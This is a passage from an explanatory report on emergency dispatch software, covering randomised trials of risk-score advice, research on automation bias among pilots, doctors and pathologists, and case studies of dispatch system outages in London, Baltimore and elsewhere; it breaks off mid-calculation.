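The dispatcher ticked the patients to compare and pressed a button. The computer then calculated a risk score for each and, at random, either showed or hid the result. If the result was shown, a mark appeared beside the patient with the highest score, in red for high confidence and orange for lower confidence. Whether or not the result was shown, the dispatcher, before sending the ambulance, conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls.

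The model behind the score uses gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It had 2,367 inputs. Most were words and word pairs from the nurses' notes or answers to the scripted questions, and the rest covered things like age, location and time of call. From these the model estimates the probabilities of the four outcomes listed earlier: abnormal findings ($p_1$), lights and sirens ($p_2$), treatment ($p_3$), and admission or death ($p_4$). With the weights already given, the score is:

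$$R = 4p_1 + 2p_2 + p_3 + p_4$$

Suppose a woman with a fever has probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40, and a man with a broken hip has 0.10, 0.05, 0.90 and 0.70. Her score is 2.3 and his is 2.1, so the mark appears beside her. With equal weights, the totals would be 1.3 and 1.75, and he would go first. He is more likely to need treatment and a hospital bed, but she is more likely to be in danger when the crew arrives.

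The researchers judged each choice by the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse, breathing and temperature. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS. The trial covered 1,245 situations involving 2,764 patients:

| | Advice shown (660 situations) | Advice hidden (585 situations) |
|---|---|---|
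| Ambulance went to the sickest patient | 68.3% | 62.5% |
| Dispatcher chose the patient with the highest risk score | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance | 96 seconds | 202 seconds |

The odds of a correct choice were 1.28 times as high with advice, with a 95% interval from 1.00 to 1.63. An odds ratio of 1.00 would mean no effect, so the result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Some vital signs were missing, and the researchers filled the gaps with repeated random estimates. They found that changing the random number generator's starting point could change whether the result was significant. They rightly ask readers not to treat the p-value as a pass-or-fail test.

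This uncertainty is partly due to the trial ending early, which widened the interval. The researchers planned to include 1,500 situations but stopped short because one of them needed the results for a doctoral thesis. Stopping a trial when the results look good exaggerates the effect, but stopping for a thesis deadline shouldn't, and the team had written its main analysis before extracting the outcome data.

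A choice also counted as correct if the patient who got the ambulance and the patient who waited had the same NEWS. This rule applied equally to both groups but raised both scores, and choosing at random would have scored 55.7%. Dispatchers without advice therefore did only about seven points better than chance, and those with advice about 13, which suggests that low-priority patients are very hard to tell apart by telephone.

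NEWS is itself a substitute measure based on vital signs, which may be nearly normal in a patient in severe pain from a broken hip. Spangler and colleagues chose NEWS partly because the model had not learned to predict it, so neither the software nor the dispatchers would have an unfair advantage. This is only partly convincing, because they had also set the 4:2:1:1 weights to make the risk score behave like NEWS, and dispatchers had no such guidance. At the Uppsala site, the advice produced a similar gain, from 63.0% to 69.6%, on a combined measure of the four outcomes the model does predict.

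Neither trial shows whether advice helps patients survive. Spangler and colleagues counted deaths within 30 days, but only as a sign of which patients had been sickest. The Copenhagen investigators told Zicari and colleagues that a study of patient outcomes would have needed several centres or about eight years.

### How far dispatchers followed the advice

Without seeing the advice, Swedish dispatchers chose the same patient as the model 54.0% of the time, not much more than chance. When they saw it, they did so 80.9% of the time. There was no clear sign that this changed as the trial went on.

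Some dispatchers may have tried to get advice that the computer had withheld. The software gave repeat requests for the same patients the same treatment, but a dispatcher could get a new random assignment by adding another patient to the list. More situations ended up in the group with advice than a 50/50 random assignment would usually produce. The researchers also discarded 350 comparisons because no ambulance had left before the next comparison of the same patients, and 200 of these had started in the group without advice.

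Dispatchers largely ignored the colours, following the model in 81.7% of red cases and 80.3% of orange ones, although its choice was correct more often in red cases (78.5%) than in orange ones (67.4%). The researchers had expected dispatchers to follow red more often. Dispatchers may have ignored the colours because the mark beside a name was enough to act on when they were busy.

Spangler and colleagues estimate that 72.2% of choices would have been correct if dispatchers had followed every recommendation, compared with the actual 68.3%. If dispatchers had followed the model in every red case and kept their own decisions in the orange ones, the figure would have been 71.8%. Almost all of the possible gain therefore lies in the red cases, and a service could pursue it without pressing staff to follow uncertain recommendations. These estimates were made after the trial, and they give no weight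 to a dispatcher's reasons for overruling the model unless those reasons are reflected in the vital signs. A nurse who knew that one patient was alone and frightened, for example, may have had a good reason to send the ambulance there first.

The advice also made some choices worse. It moved about 27 in every 100 choices towards the model's choice of patient (80.9 minus 54.0), but the net gain was only about six. Random choices would score 55.7%. If every situation had involved two patients, that score would imply ties in about 11% of situations, where changing the choice makes no difference. That leaves about 24 changes that mattered. A net gain of six would then require about 15 improvements and nine changes that sent the ambulance to the less sick patient. This is a rough estimate, because some situations involved three or more patients and the published article gives only the net result.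 It suggests that dispatchers' willingness to follow the advice led to a good deal of error as well as the benefit.

Dispatchers with advice sent the ambulance 106 seconds sooner after pressing the button, but the faster decisions are hard to interpret for the same reason. The dispatchers may have settled easy cases quickly or talked less with the nurses, who could have caught a mistake.

### An interruption and a requested comparison

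Both trials put a statistical model in front of trained staff, but the advice came at very different moments:

| | Copenhagen | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the advice | The model, in the middle of a call | The dispatcher, by pressing a button |
| Correct without advice | 90.5% of flagged arrests | 62.5% of choices |
| How often the advice is right | 17.8% of alerts | 72.2% of recommendations |
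| Cost of following wrong advice | An unnecessary full response | A sicker patient waits longer |

Software could change a dispatcher's decision much more easily in Sweden than in Copenhagen. Swedish dispatchers had stopped to make a choice, often had no strong preference, and were going to send exactly one ambulance whatever the software recommended. In Copenhagen, dispatchers were already talking to the caller and forming a view when the alert appeared, and acting on it meant changing course and committing two more vehicles.

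Spangler and colleagues conclude from the two trials that services need to learn how to build trust in such tools. More trust would probably have improved the Swedish results, at least in the red cases. It would help less in Copenhagen, where an alert that contradicted the dispatcher was right perhaps one time in 29. Reducing false alerts would improve such a system more than training dispatchers to follow it, and Blomberg and colleagues also call for higher specificity. Lee and colleagues, reviewing the field in September 2026, still want real-world evaluation before such systems enter routine use.

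The trials also differed in country, period, software and the urgency of the patients, which limits the comparison. People may take advice more readily when they request it than when it interrupts them, but this is only a plausible interpretation of two results, because no trial has given the same dispatchers both kinds of advice.

The reported results of the Copenhagen trial do not show how dispatchers respond to wrong advice. In the trial, 2,122 false alerts appeared on dispatchers' screens and another 2,161 were hidden. If dispatchers had sent more full responses in the first group than in the second, that would have suggested the false alerts misled them. But the main analysis left out every call without a confirmed arrest, and Blomberg and colleagues report the responses to false alerts for both groups together. The Swedish estimate of nine worse choices in every 100 is indirect, and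 it cannot show whether those dispatchers first reached the right answer and then abandoned it.

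## Over-reliance on wrong recommendations

An operator makes an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the software did not flag it. For example, a dispatcher makes an error of commission by sending the recommended ambulance even though the map shows a river between it and the patient. A call-taker makes an error of omission if she would normally have suspected a cardiac arrest but stops asking questions because no alert has appeared.

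Errors of omission are harder to count because people also miss things without software. Researchers can attribute these errors to the software only if a comparison group without it makes fewer of them. The two dispatch trials measured neither type of error directly, and most of the evidence comes from flight simulators and from doctors reading written cases or images.

### Why operators follow wrong advice

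If a dispatcher follows a wrong recommendation to send an ambulance from across a river, she may have noticed the river but assumed that the software had allowed for it. This is automation bias, which means giving automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants. Or she may never have looked at the map because the recommendations had been right all month, which researchers call complacency.

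The operator may also have had a good reason not to check the proposal. If checking every proposal takes more time from patients than it saves them, she is justified in trusting proposals unchecked, even though this will occasionally end badly. A bad outcome alone therefore does not show that she was biased.

Alternatively, she may have known about the river and sent the ambulance anyway because her managers penalise staff who override the computer. London's control room staff were in a similar position on 26 October 1992, when they were supposed to use only the computer's proposed allocations. Training staff to be more sceptical of the computer does not help if their managers make them follow it.

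The dispatch log looks the same in all these cases. Recording what the operator looked at would help only partly. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that warns doctors about drug errors, cites studies in which people opened the information that showed the automation was wrong and still made the error, which it calls "looking-but-not-seeing". The literature also blurs the boundary between automation bias and complacency. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, a standard reference, described automation bias as blind trust that often replaces the search for information. That description also covers the dispatcher who never looked at the map.

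People also defer to advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice significantly lowered accuracy under either label. Some of what researchers measure as automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to defer to confident advice, which would remain if an emergency service replaced the software with a senior colleague.

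### Experiments in simulated cockpits

The psychologist Linda Skitka, working with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, ran the founding experiments on over-reliance in the 1990s. *Automation*, her final report to NASA, describes one with 80 students. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press.

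The aid was right about 88 of 100 events. It stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Their average numbers of correct responses were:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6 events) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
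| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid followed 65% of its wrong instructions. They also missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while students without the aid missed 3% of those events. Students without the aid have a perfect score in the third row because they had no wrong instructions to follow.

The aid still improved the total score, with about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about six fewer where it was wrong or silent. It failed on 12% of events. If the students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the benefit would have disappeared at a failure rate of about 20%.

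The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so exaggerated faith in the aid does not explain their errors. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. This suggests that a service should monitor what its operators check as well as ask how much they trust the software.

Professional pilots have also acted on false warnings, though they have more reason to be careful than students earning course credit. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would also show a real fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, then wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone would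 not be enough to diagnose a fire.

Goddard and colleagues published a systematic review of clinical decision support in 2012. Rosbach and colleagues report that clinicians in the reviewed studies abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), the review also found that the errors depended on how the software presented its advice and how much effort users put into checking it. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a later meta-analysis, which found that wrong advice made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely.

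### Doctors given wrong advice by newer systems

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of doctors in both groups consulted the model.

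Doctors given unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and named the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases. Those given flawed advice scored 73.3% and named the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases. Only half of the flawed group's recommendations contained errors. If these doctors did as well as the first group on the other three cases, the errors lowered the rate of correct diagnoses by almost 29 percentage points where they occurred. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much worse wrong advice is than no advice.

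*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while wrong recommendations made the professionals significantly less accurate than when they worked alone.

Even doctors who have already given a correct answer can change it to a wrong one after seeing a language model's answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each, then showed them a language model's answers with sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

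Chanda and colleagues found that physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of the 48 decisions where they were initially right and the model was wrong. They did so in only 8 of the 23 decisions where they judged that at least one cited source supported the model's answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where they saw no such support. Citations were not assigned at random, so some physicians may have rated a source as supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Either way, displaying sources does not protect readers who misjudge what those sources support.

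The largest effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience therefore reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. Few services would buy a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so these figures do not predict an error rate in practice.

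None of these tests closely resembles a control room. The doctors in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes per case, no distressed callers, and all the facts on the page. Skitka's students had to manage a joystick and had ten seconds to notice each gauge, which is closer to the way a dispatcher has to divide attention. However, the evidence they needed was always accurate and on the screen.

The closest study to this problem is a simulation in five Norwegian medical call centres. In *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation* (2026), Fotland, Berge and colleagues had 22 nurses handle the same 15 scripted calls twice, five months apart. The second time, software suggested questions and organised the notes. The overall rating for medical quality rose slightly, from 6.83 to 7.16 out of 10, but the nurses became significantly worse at collecting the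 patient's location, for which the software had no question or field.

This looks like a serious error of omission, since an ambulance needs an address before anything else. Fotland and colleagues suggest that the prompts may have drawn the nurses' attention away from tasks the prompts did not cover. The study cannot prove this, because every nurse used the software in the second round and something else may have changed in the five months between rounds. The software had also learned from the same 15 cases used in the test, so it could perform worse on ordinary calls.

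### What ten seconds changed

Control room staff often work under time pressure, so it matters whether time pressure makes people more likely to follow wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues tested this with 28 pathology professionals, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first without AI and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a real AI system. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

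The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of genetic test requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, the participant had been right alone but was wrong when using the software, which was also wrong. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the software was right, so the chance of being misled by a wrong estimate was higher. But people's estimates also vary from one fortnight to the next, so some of the 38 might have changed without the software.

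This happened equally often with and without the time limit, in 19 of 280 estimates each. When rushed, participants moved further towards the software's estimate, covering on average 54% of the distance instead of 48%. Their wrong estimates also missed the true value by more, 28 percentage points compared with 19. This difference in the size of the errors could easily be due to chance, because each group had only 19 cases and they varied widely.

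Earlier studies also disagree. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. A countdown clock also doesn't reproduce the pressure of an emergency well. A dispatcher is short of time because other patients are waiting and the radio is busy, and a mistake may be fatal. It would be reasonable to plan for somewhat greater reliance during busy hours, but there is little evidence that it occurs.

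### Why average accuracy can be the wrong goal

Suppose a program's advice is right in 95% of cases and a dispatcher can only accept or reject it. Rejecting right advice leads to an error, and rejecting wrong advice leads to a correct decision. A trusting dispatcher accepts all the right advice and catches 20% of the wrong advice. A sceptical one accepts 90% of the right advice and catches 80% of the wrong. Their accuracy is:

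$$\text{Trusting: } 0.95 \times 1.00 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.960$$

$$\text{Sceptical: } 0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.895$$

In 1,000 decisions, the trusting dispatcher makes 40 errors, all from following wrong advice. The sceptical dispatcher makes 105 errors, 10 from following wrong advice and 95 from rejecting right advice. A manager who compared only their accuracy, 96% against 89.5%, would want every dispatcher to be trusting, even though the trusting dispatcher follows wrong advice four times as often.

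If following wrong advice does $H$ times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the total harm is $40H$ for the trusting dispatcher and $95 + 10H$ for the sceptical one. These are equal at $H \approx 3.2$. Suppose that rejecting right advice means sending the second-best ambulance, which arrives two minutes later, while following wrong advice sends a crew to the wrong street and delays its arrival by ten minutes. Then $H$ is 5, and the delays total 400 minutes for the trusting dispatcher and 290 for the sceptical one, who does less harm despite being less accurate.

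When a system warns of cardiac arrest, rejecting a correct warning usually does more harm than accepting a false one. Trusting the system is then even more valuable than its accuracy figures suggest, as long as false warnings are not too common.

Scepticism also does more harm as the software improves. If 99% of the advice is right and the dispatchers behave as before, the sceptical dispatcher does better only if following wrong advice is more than 16.5 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that people over-rely more on highly accurate automation, so the remaining errors may also be harder to catch.

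An average improvement can hide this problem. In the pathology study, assistance brought participants' estimates closer to the truth overall, but when participants crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the software, they were wrong 38 times and right 29 times. That threshold determines whether a tissue sample is suitable for the genetic test, so these changes made judgments of suitability worse on balance.

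If a service can help its dispatchers tell right recommendations from wrong ones, it does not have to choose between trust and scepticism. A dispatcher who accepts 98% of the right recommendations and catches 60% of the wrong ones is correct 96.1% of the time. This dispatcher is as accurate as the trusting one but follows half as many wrong recommendations.

### "A person has the final say"

Agencies often argue that a recommendation system is safe because a person makes the decision. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

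1. The operator can detect a wrong recommendation.
2. The operator has time to check before acting.
3. The operator has the authority to reject it.
4. The operator's judgement is independent of the software's.

If all four are true, the operator should stop most wrong recommendations before they affect a patient.

To detect a wrong recommendation, operators need evidence that the software did not have or did not use. A call-taker who hears gasping on the line has such evidence, but a dispatcher working from the same wrong address that the software used does not. Having good evidence does not guarantee that operators will detect the error. Students in Skitka's experiment followed most of the wrong instructions even though they had accurate gauges in front of them. When the software misses something, the operator has no recommendation to review.

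The time dispatchers have to check recommendations depends on their workload. A dispatcher who receives 40 recommendations an hour and needs 30 seconds to check each one spends 20 minutes of every hour checking. At 100 recommendations an hour, checking takes 50 minutes, which leaves only 10 for the radio and all other work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify, so dispatchers may be least likely to check the recommendations that most need it.

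Dispatchers may have little authority in practice to reject a proposal, even where the law requires human oversight or where, as in Seattle, official statements say that dispatchers decide. If a dispatcher can blame the computer after following a wrong proposal but has to explain herself to a manager after rejecting a right one, she will protect herself by accepting proposals she doubts. Managers can find out whether this is happening by asking dispatchers about recent proposals that they accepted but thought were wrong.

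People most often take for granted that the reviewer judges independently of the software. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases and an independent reviewer misses 20% of those errors, wrong recommendations get through in 1% of all cases. If the reviewer defers to the software and misses 80% of its errors, that rises to 4%.

A reviewer can miss so many of the system's errors because the same cases are hard for both. In the Danish recordings from 2014, for example, dispatchers missed most of the cardiac arrests that the model missed, although they had never seen its output. Seeing a recommendation can also change the reviewer's own judgement. In the pathology study, the software's estimate had a weight of 0.44 in the participants' final answers, compared with 0.55 for their own earlier estimates.

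A second person doesn't necessarily provide an independent check. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs who shared responsibility for the gauges and map, all using the same fallible aid. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. Both members of a pair saw the aid's messages, so a colleague who forms a view without seeing the recommendation might still help.

Defenders of human review can argue that reviewers don't need to be perfect or fully independent, as long as they prevent more harm than they cause. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) offers good evidence for this. In a randomised crossover trial, pathologists made 5,264 observations with AI assistance, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. Adopting the AI's error made the pathologist less accurate in only 12 of those 120 observations (10%). The physicians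 studied by Chanda and colleagues also resisted wrong advice about two thirds of the time.

Another reason for human review is that operators often have knowledge the software lacks, as staff did in London before October 1992 and do at the Welsh critical care desk.

But reviewers can also reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors who used a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors working with AI again did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

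In those written cases, the model had all the information the doctors had, but in an emergency call the software rarely has everything the operator knows. The reply is therefore strongest where operators have their own source of information, such as the caller's voice or a crew on the radio, and weakest where they see only the software's inputs on a screen. Even then, it shows only that human review can make a system safer. To show that review makes the system safe, which is the claim the reply is meant to defend, a service would have to measure how many wrong recommendations its operators catch and how much harm the rest would do.

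### Deciding first, and seeing why

Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to the research that *Trusting the Tool* reviews, but some over-reliance remains. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, yet they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the model contradicted. Because no physicians saw the recommendation before answering, the study cannot show how many more correct answers they would have abandoned that way. Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion, and both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources.

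Deciding before seeing the software's recommendation takes time, so it suits some emergency tasks better than others. A call-taker forms an opinion about the patient anyway, so the software could wait for her to enter a category and interrupt only if its own category differs. Only those calls would then be delayed. Choosing among 30 moving ambulances without help is much slower, and a dispatcher who had to do it for every call would lose most of the benefit of the software.

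Showing how confident the software is has a weaker record. Swedish dispatchers followed its low-confidence recommendations almost as often as its high-confidence ones. Explanations have disappointed as well:

- *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.
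- In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians saw a model's answer and then its reasoning. Seeing the reasoning did not reduce the influence of biased answers.
- Rosbach and colleagues' software marked the cells it had detected, and participants still followed some of its errors.

*Trusting the Tool* helps to explain these results. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A paragraph about why a patient is probably in cardiac arrest takes time to read and may be persuasive even when it is wrong. A dispatcher can read "Nearest bridge: 6 km" in a second and see what is wrong with the proposal. A control room should therefore favour short facts that the operator can check against other information, such as the age of a vehicle's reported position or the distance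 between the recorded street and the caller's phone.

Listing alternatives should make a bad proposal easier to reject, but there is no direct evidence that it does. A list may do little to help a dispatcher in a hurry, who can pick the top option as quickly as she would accept a single proposal.

### Training and workload

Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions, others that they must, and some also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

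Teaching students about the errors was the only intervention that clearly helped. These students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who had learned only that they could check. Students told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a statistically significant improvement, and the word "Verify" had no effect. No form of training reduced errors of omission. A student has something definite to check when an instruction appears, but must watch every gauge all the time to avoid an omission.

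Practising with automation failures is meant to give operators experience of catching wrong advice, but *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* lists it among the remedies that have had little success, along with teaching people about the bias and prompting them to verify. The 20-hour course in Pakistan did not protect doctors from planted errors either, although the trial had no untrained group, and untrained doctors might have done worse.

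Drills could still be useful for teaching dispatchers the specific errors their service's software makes. If the program ignores rivers, for example, dispatchers could be taught to look for one whenever it proposes a vehicle from the north bank. They would then know when to check and what to look for, which they would not learn from a general instruction to be critical of the computer. Nobody appears to have tested such specific training in a dispatch centre, and correcting the software would be better where that is possible.

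Errors of omission probably need a change to the software or the procedure. A compulsory location field in the Norwegian prototype would have given the nurses a reminder. A service can also keep a list of questions that call-takers ask on every call, whatever the software suggests, but the list has to be short because each question delays help.

Limiting workload is a sensible precaution, but there is little direct evidence for it. Rosbach and colleagues note that most human-factors research links automation bias to multitasking, but it also occurs when people have only one task. Removing the ten-second limit in their study reduced reliance only from 54% to 48%, so extra time alone may not change much. Limiting workload is useful mainly because it makes other remedies possible. For example, a dispatcher who can check the doubtful proposals when there are 40 an hour can check very few when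 there are 100.

A manager can set such a limit for an ordinary shift by adding staff or giving each dispatcher a smaller area. The limit is hardest to keep during a storm or major accident, when calls arrive faster than staffing plans allow for.

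## Outages, surges in demand and fallback

Availability is the share of time for which a system works. A target of 99.9% allows about 8.8 hours of downtime a year. The harm an outage does depends on when it happens. London Ambulance Service normally receives 700 to 800 calls between midnight and 6am, but more than 2,500 on New Year's Day, according to its *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017). An hour without the dispatch system therefore affects over three times as many callers that night as on an ordinary night.

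The service had ten unplanned outages between December 2013 and November 2016. Based on the start and end times it reported, they lasted about 34 hours in total, so availability was roughly 99.87%. Eight of the ten raised no significant concerns. The system then failed for up to 90 minutes on New Year's Day 2017. If that had been the only outage that year, availability for 2017 would have been 99.98%.

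Counting affected calls instead of hours doesn't help much. A 90-minute outage at London's New Year call rate would affect about 625 of the 1.6 million calls the city receives in a year, or 0.04%. A service would learn more by deciding how long an outage it could tolerate at its busiest and testing whether its staff could cope for that long.

Outages and peaks in demand can coincide for reasons other than chance. Heavy use can expose a fault that had done no harm for months, as it did in London. A date can also cause an outage at a busy time. Police1 reports that the Los Angeles County sheriff's dispatch system went down on a New Year's Eve because staff could not log on with the new year.

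### One fault, every open incident

A wrong recommendation usually affects one or two patients, but an outage of the whole system affects every open incident at once, because dispatchers lose the waiting list and the position of every vehicle. Engineers guard against this with backups, but a backup is much less useful if the fault that stops the main system can also disable it. A single fault that disables several parts meant to fail independently is called a common-cause failure.

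If a main server and its backup are each down 0.1% of the time and their faults are independent, both are down at once for about 32 seconds a year. That rises to about 26 minutes, or 50 times as long, if one fault in twenty disables both.

In October 2025, a power cut hit an emergency call centre in Victoria, Australia. The backup system did not start, and the dispatch software also failed at two other centres that still had electricity, according to *Power outage takes out Victoria's Triple Zero dispatch software* (Davis, 2025). The power returned after 90 minutes, but staff worked with pen and paper until 4am. In August 2024, a contractor in Washington, DC, mistakenly sent a change meant for a few test devices to all devices, which brought down the dispatch system, according to Fox 5 DC's *DC addresses problems with 911 call center response following outage*.

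Washington's telephones kept working because they ran on a separate system. Police1's *Calif. dispatch center forced to reroute calls amid technical issues* (2026) describes how Oakland's centre lost its phone lines, internet and dispatch software together in October 2026 and had to reroute calls. A service that plans to fall back on the telephone should check that its phones and software don't share a connection.

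The mechanism that switches to a backup can also fail. New Zealand's civil defence website crashed during a tsunami alert in July 2026, after a year of extensive load tests. Pennington (2026), in *Civil Defence website crash during tsunami alert due to third-party problems*, attributes the crash to a firewall fault combined with a global outage of the software that controlled the switch to the backup site. The website's only role was to inform the public, and residents still got alerts by text.

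### London, 4 November 1992

A week after London's ambulance service abandoned fully computerised dispatch, the part of the system still in use crashed. Shortly after 2am it slowed and then locked up, and restarting the workstations did not help. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry team traced the crash to a change a programmer had made about three weeks earlier. The new code took up a little memory on the main server every time the system mobilised a vehicle, and never released it.

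The inquiry team thought conventional testing would probably have missed the fault. If the service handled 1,500 mobilisations a day, the memory took more than 30,000 mobilisations to fill, so a test with 500 would have used less than 2% of it. A daily check of free memory would have revealed the decline much sooner, but the service had no full-time network manager to do it.

The backup server should have taken over. The supplier had designed it for the paperless system in the original specification, but the service had added printers as a temporary measure, and staff were working from printouts. Nobody had set up the switchover for the version with printers or tested how a server failure would affect it.

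Staff listened to the call recordings to check that they had accounted for every call, then dispatched crews by radio and telephone. The crash caused little disruption because it happened at a quiet hour.

### New Year's Day 2017

The 2017 outage also began with an old change, an upgrade 18 months earlier that had stopped a database feature called the Recycle Bin from emptying properly. Under the New Year load, the process that managed the Recycle Bin took up all the system's capacity, and the software went offline at 00:30.

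Staff switched to paper forms and a card index containing the same triage questions. They had practised this regularly, but paper was too slow to keep up with the calls. The service declared a major incident and asked neighbouring ambulance services for help, but they were busy too. It then had calls redirected automatically, and other agencies answered 494 of them.

The software was running again within 90 minutes, but full recovery took another four hours because staff had to enter the paper records while new calls kept arriving. A simple model shows how recovery can take longer than the outage itself. About 417 calls arrive each hour. If staff can handle 250 an hour on paper, 250 calls are waiting after 90 minutes. If they can handle 480 an hour with the software, the backlog then shrinks by only 63 calls an hour and takes about four hours to clear. Both handling rates are invented. On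 a normal night, with about 125 calls an hour, no backlog would form.

London shut the system down overnight for maintenance in April 2017. The upgrade failed, and staff kept working on paper until 13:30 with no measurable delays. The paper system was adequate for ordinary demand, which suggests that it failed at New Year because demand was too high.

One patient who died may have waited longer for treatment because of the outage. The patient was conscious and breathing at first, which put the call in the second-highest category, and no ambulance could leave straight away. The call handler stayed on the line. When the patient deteriorated, the service raised the priority and an ambulance arrived in 12 minutes, but the patient had died. London Ambulance Service left it to the coroner to judge the effect of the delay at an inquest that had not yet taken place. It found no other significant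 harm.

That finding deserves some caution, even though NHS England checked the report. One recommendation was that staff write cancellation times on the paper forms so that reviewers could measure delays correctly, which implies that the records from that night were incomplete.

The reviewers made 55 recommendations, and the service had completed 23 of them by June 2017. It had emptied and disabled the Recycle Bin and scheduled regular maintenance. The biggest remaining job was to rewrite its plans for outages, which reviewers had found inadequate for the busiest time of the year.

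### Failures that nobody notices

London's staff knew that their system had stopped. In Baltimore on 24 June 2025, by contrast, dispatchers told police officers that they had requested an ambulance, but the request never reached the fire department, which runs the ambulances. According to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Report Concerning the Police-Involved Death in Baltimore City on June 24, 2025* (2026), officers had restrained Dontae Melton Jr., a 31-year-old man in an apparent mental health crisis, and first asked for an ambulance at 9:48pm. They asked four more times, including after he became unresponsive. At 10:27pm they gave up waiting and drove him to hospital, where he died.

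A long malfunction in the city's dispatch system had blocked the requests. The medical examiner attributed the death to a combination of drug intoxication, overheating and restraint, so it is uncertain whether an ambulance would have saved him. The investigation covered only the police officers' conduct and did not explain the malfunction. Belson's *CAD outage, confusion highlighted in Baltimore in-custody death* describes dispatchers and firefighters discussing the outage over the radio that night, so some staff knew about it.

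A link between the fire and ambulance systems failed in much the same way during a fatal house fire in Auckland in 2024. Control-room staff did not immediately realise it had failed, according to the Otago Daily Times' *111 call went missing during fatal fire*.

A dispatcher needs to know that the other service has received a request, and a "sent" message cannot confirm this. If the software had required an acknowledgement within one minute and sounded an alarm when none came, a Baltimore dispatcher could have telephoned the fire department at 9:49pm. Acknowledging each request would take the receiving service a few seconds.

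Failures of advisory software can be even harder to notice, because most of the time the software is supposed to show nothing. The Copenhagen cardiac arrest model processed only 74.7% of calls because of downtime. Blomberg and colleagues report that the downtime fell evenly on arrests and other calls, so it did not bias the trial. But it greatly reduced the number of arrests the model could detect. If a model detects 85% of arrests in the calls it processes, and processes 74.7% of calls, it detects only about 63% of all arrests.

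During the trial, dispatchers who saw no alert could not tell whether the model was running. Suppose a service shows every alert but has the same downtime. With the trial's accuracy figures, the chance that a call without an alert concerns a cardiac arrest is:

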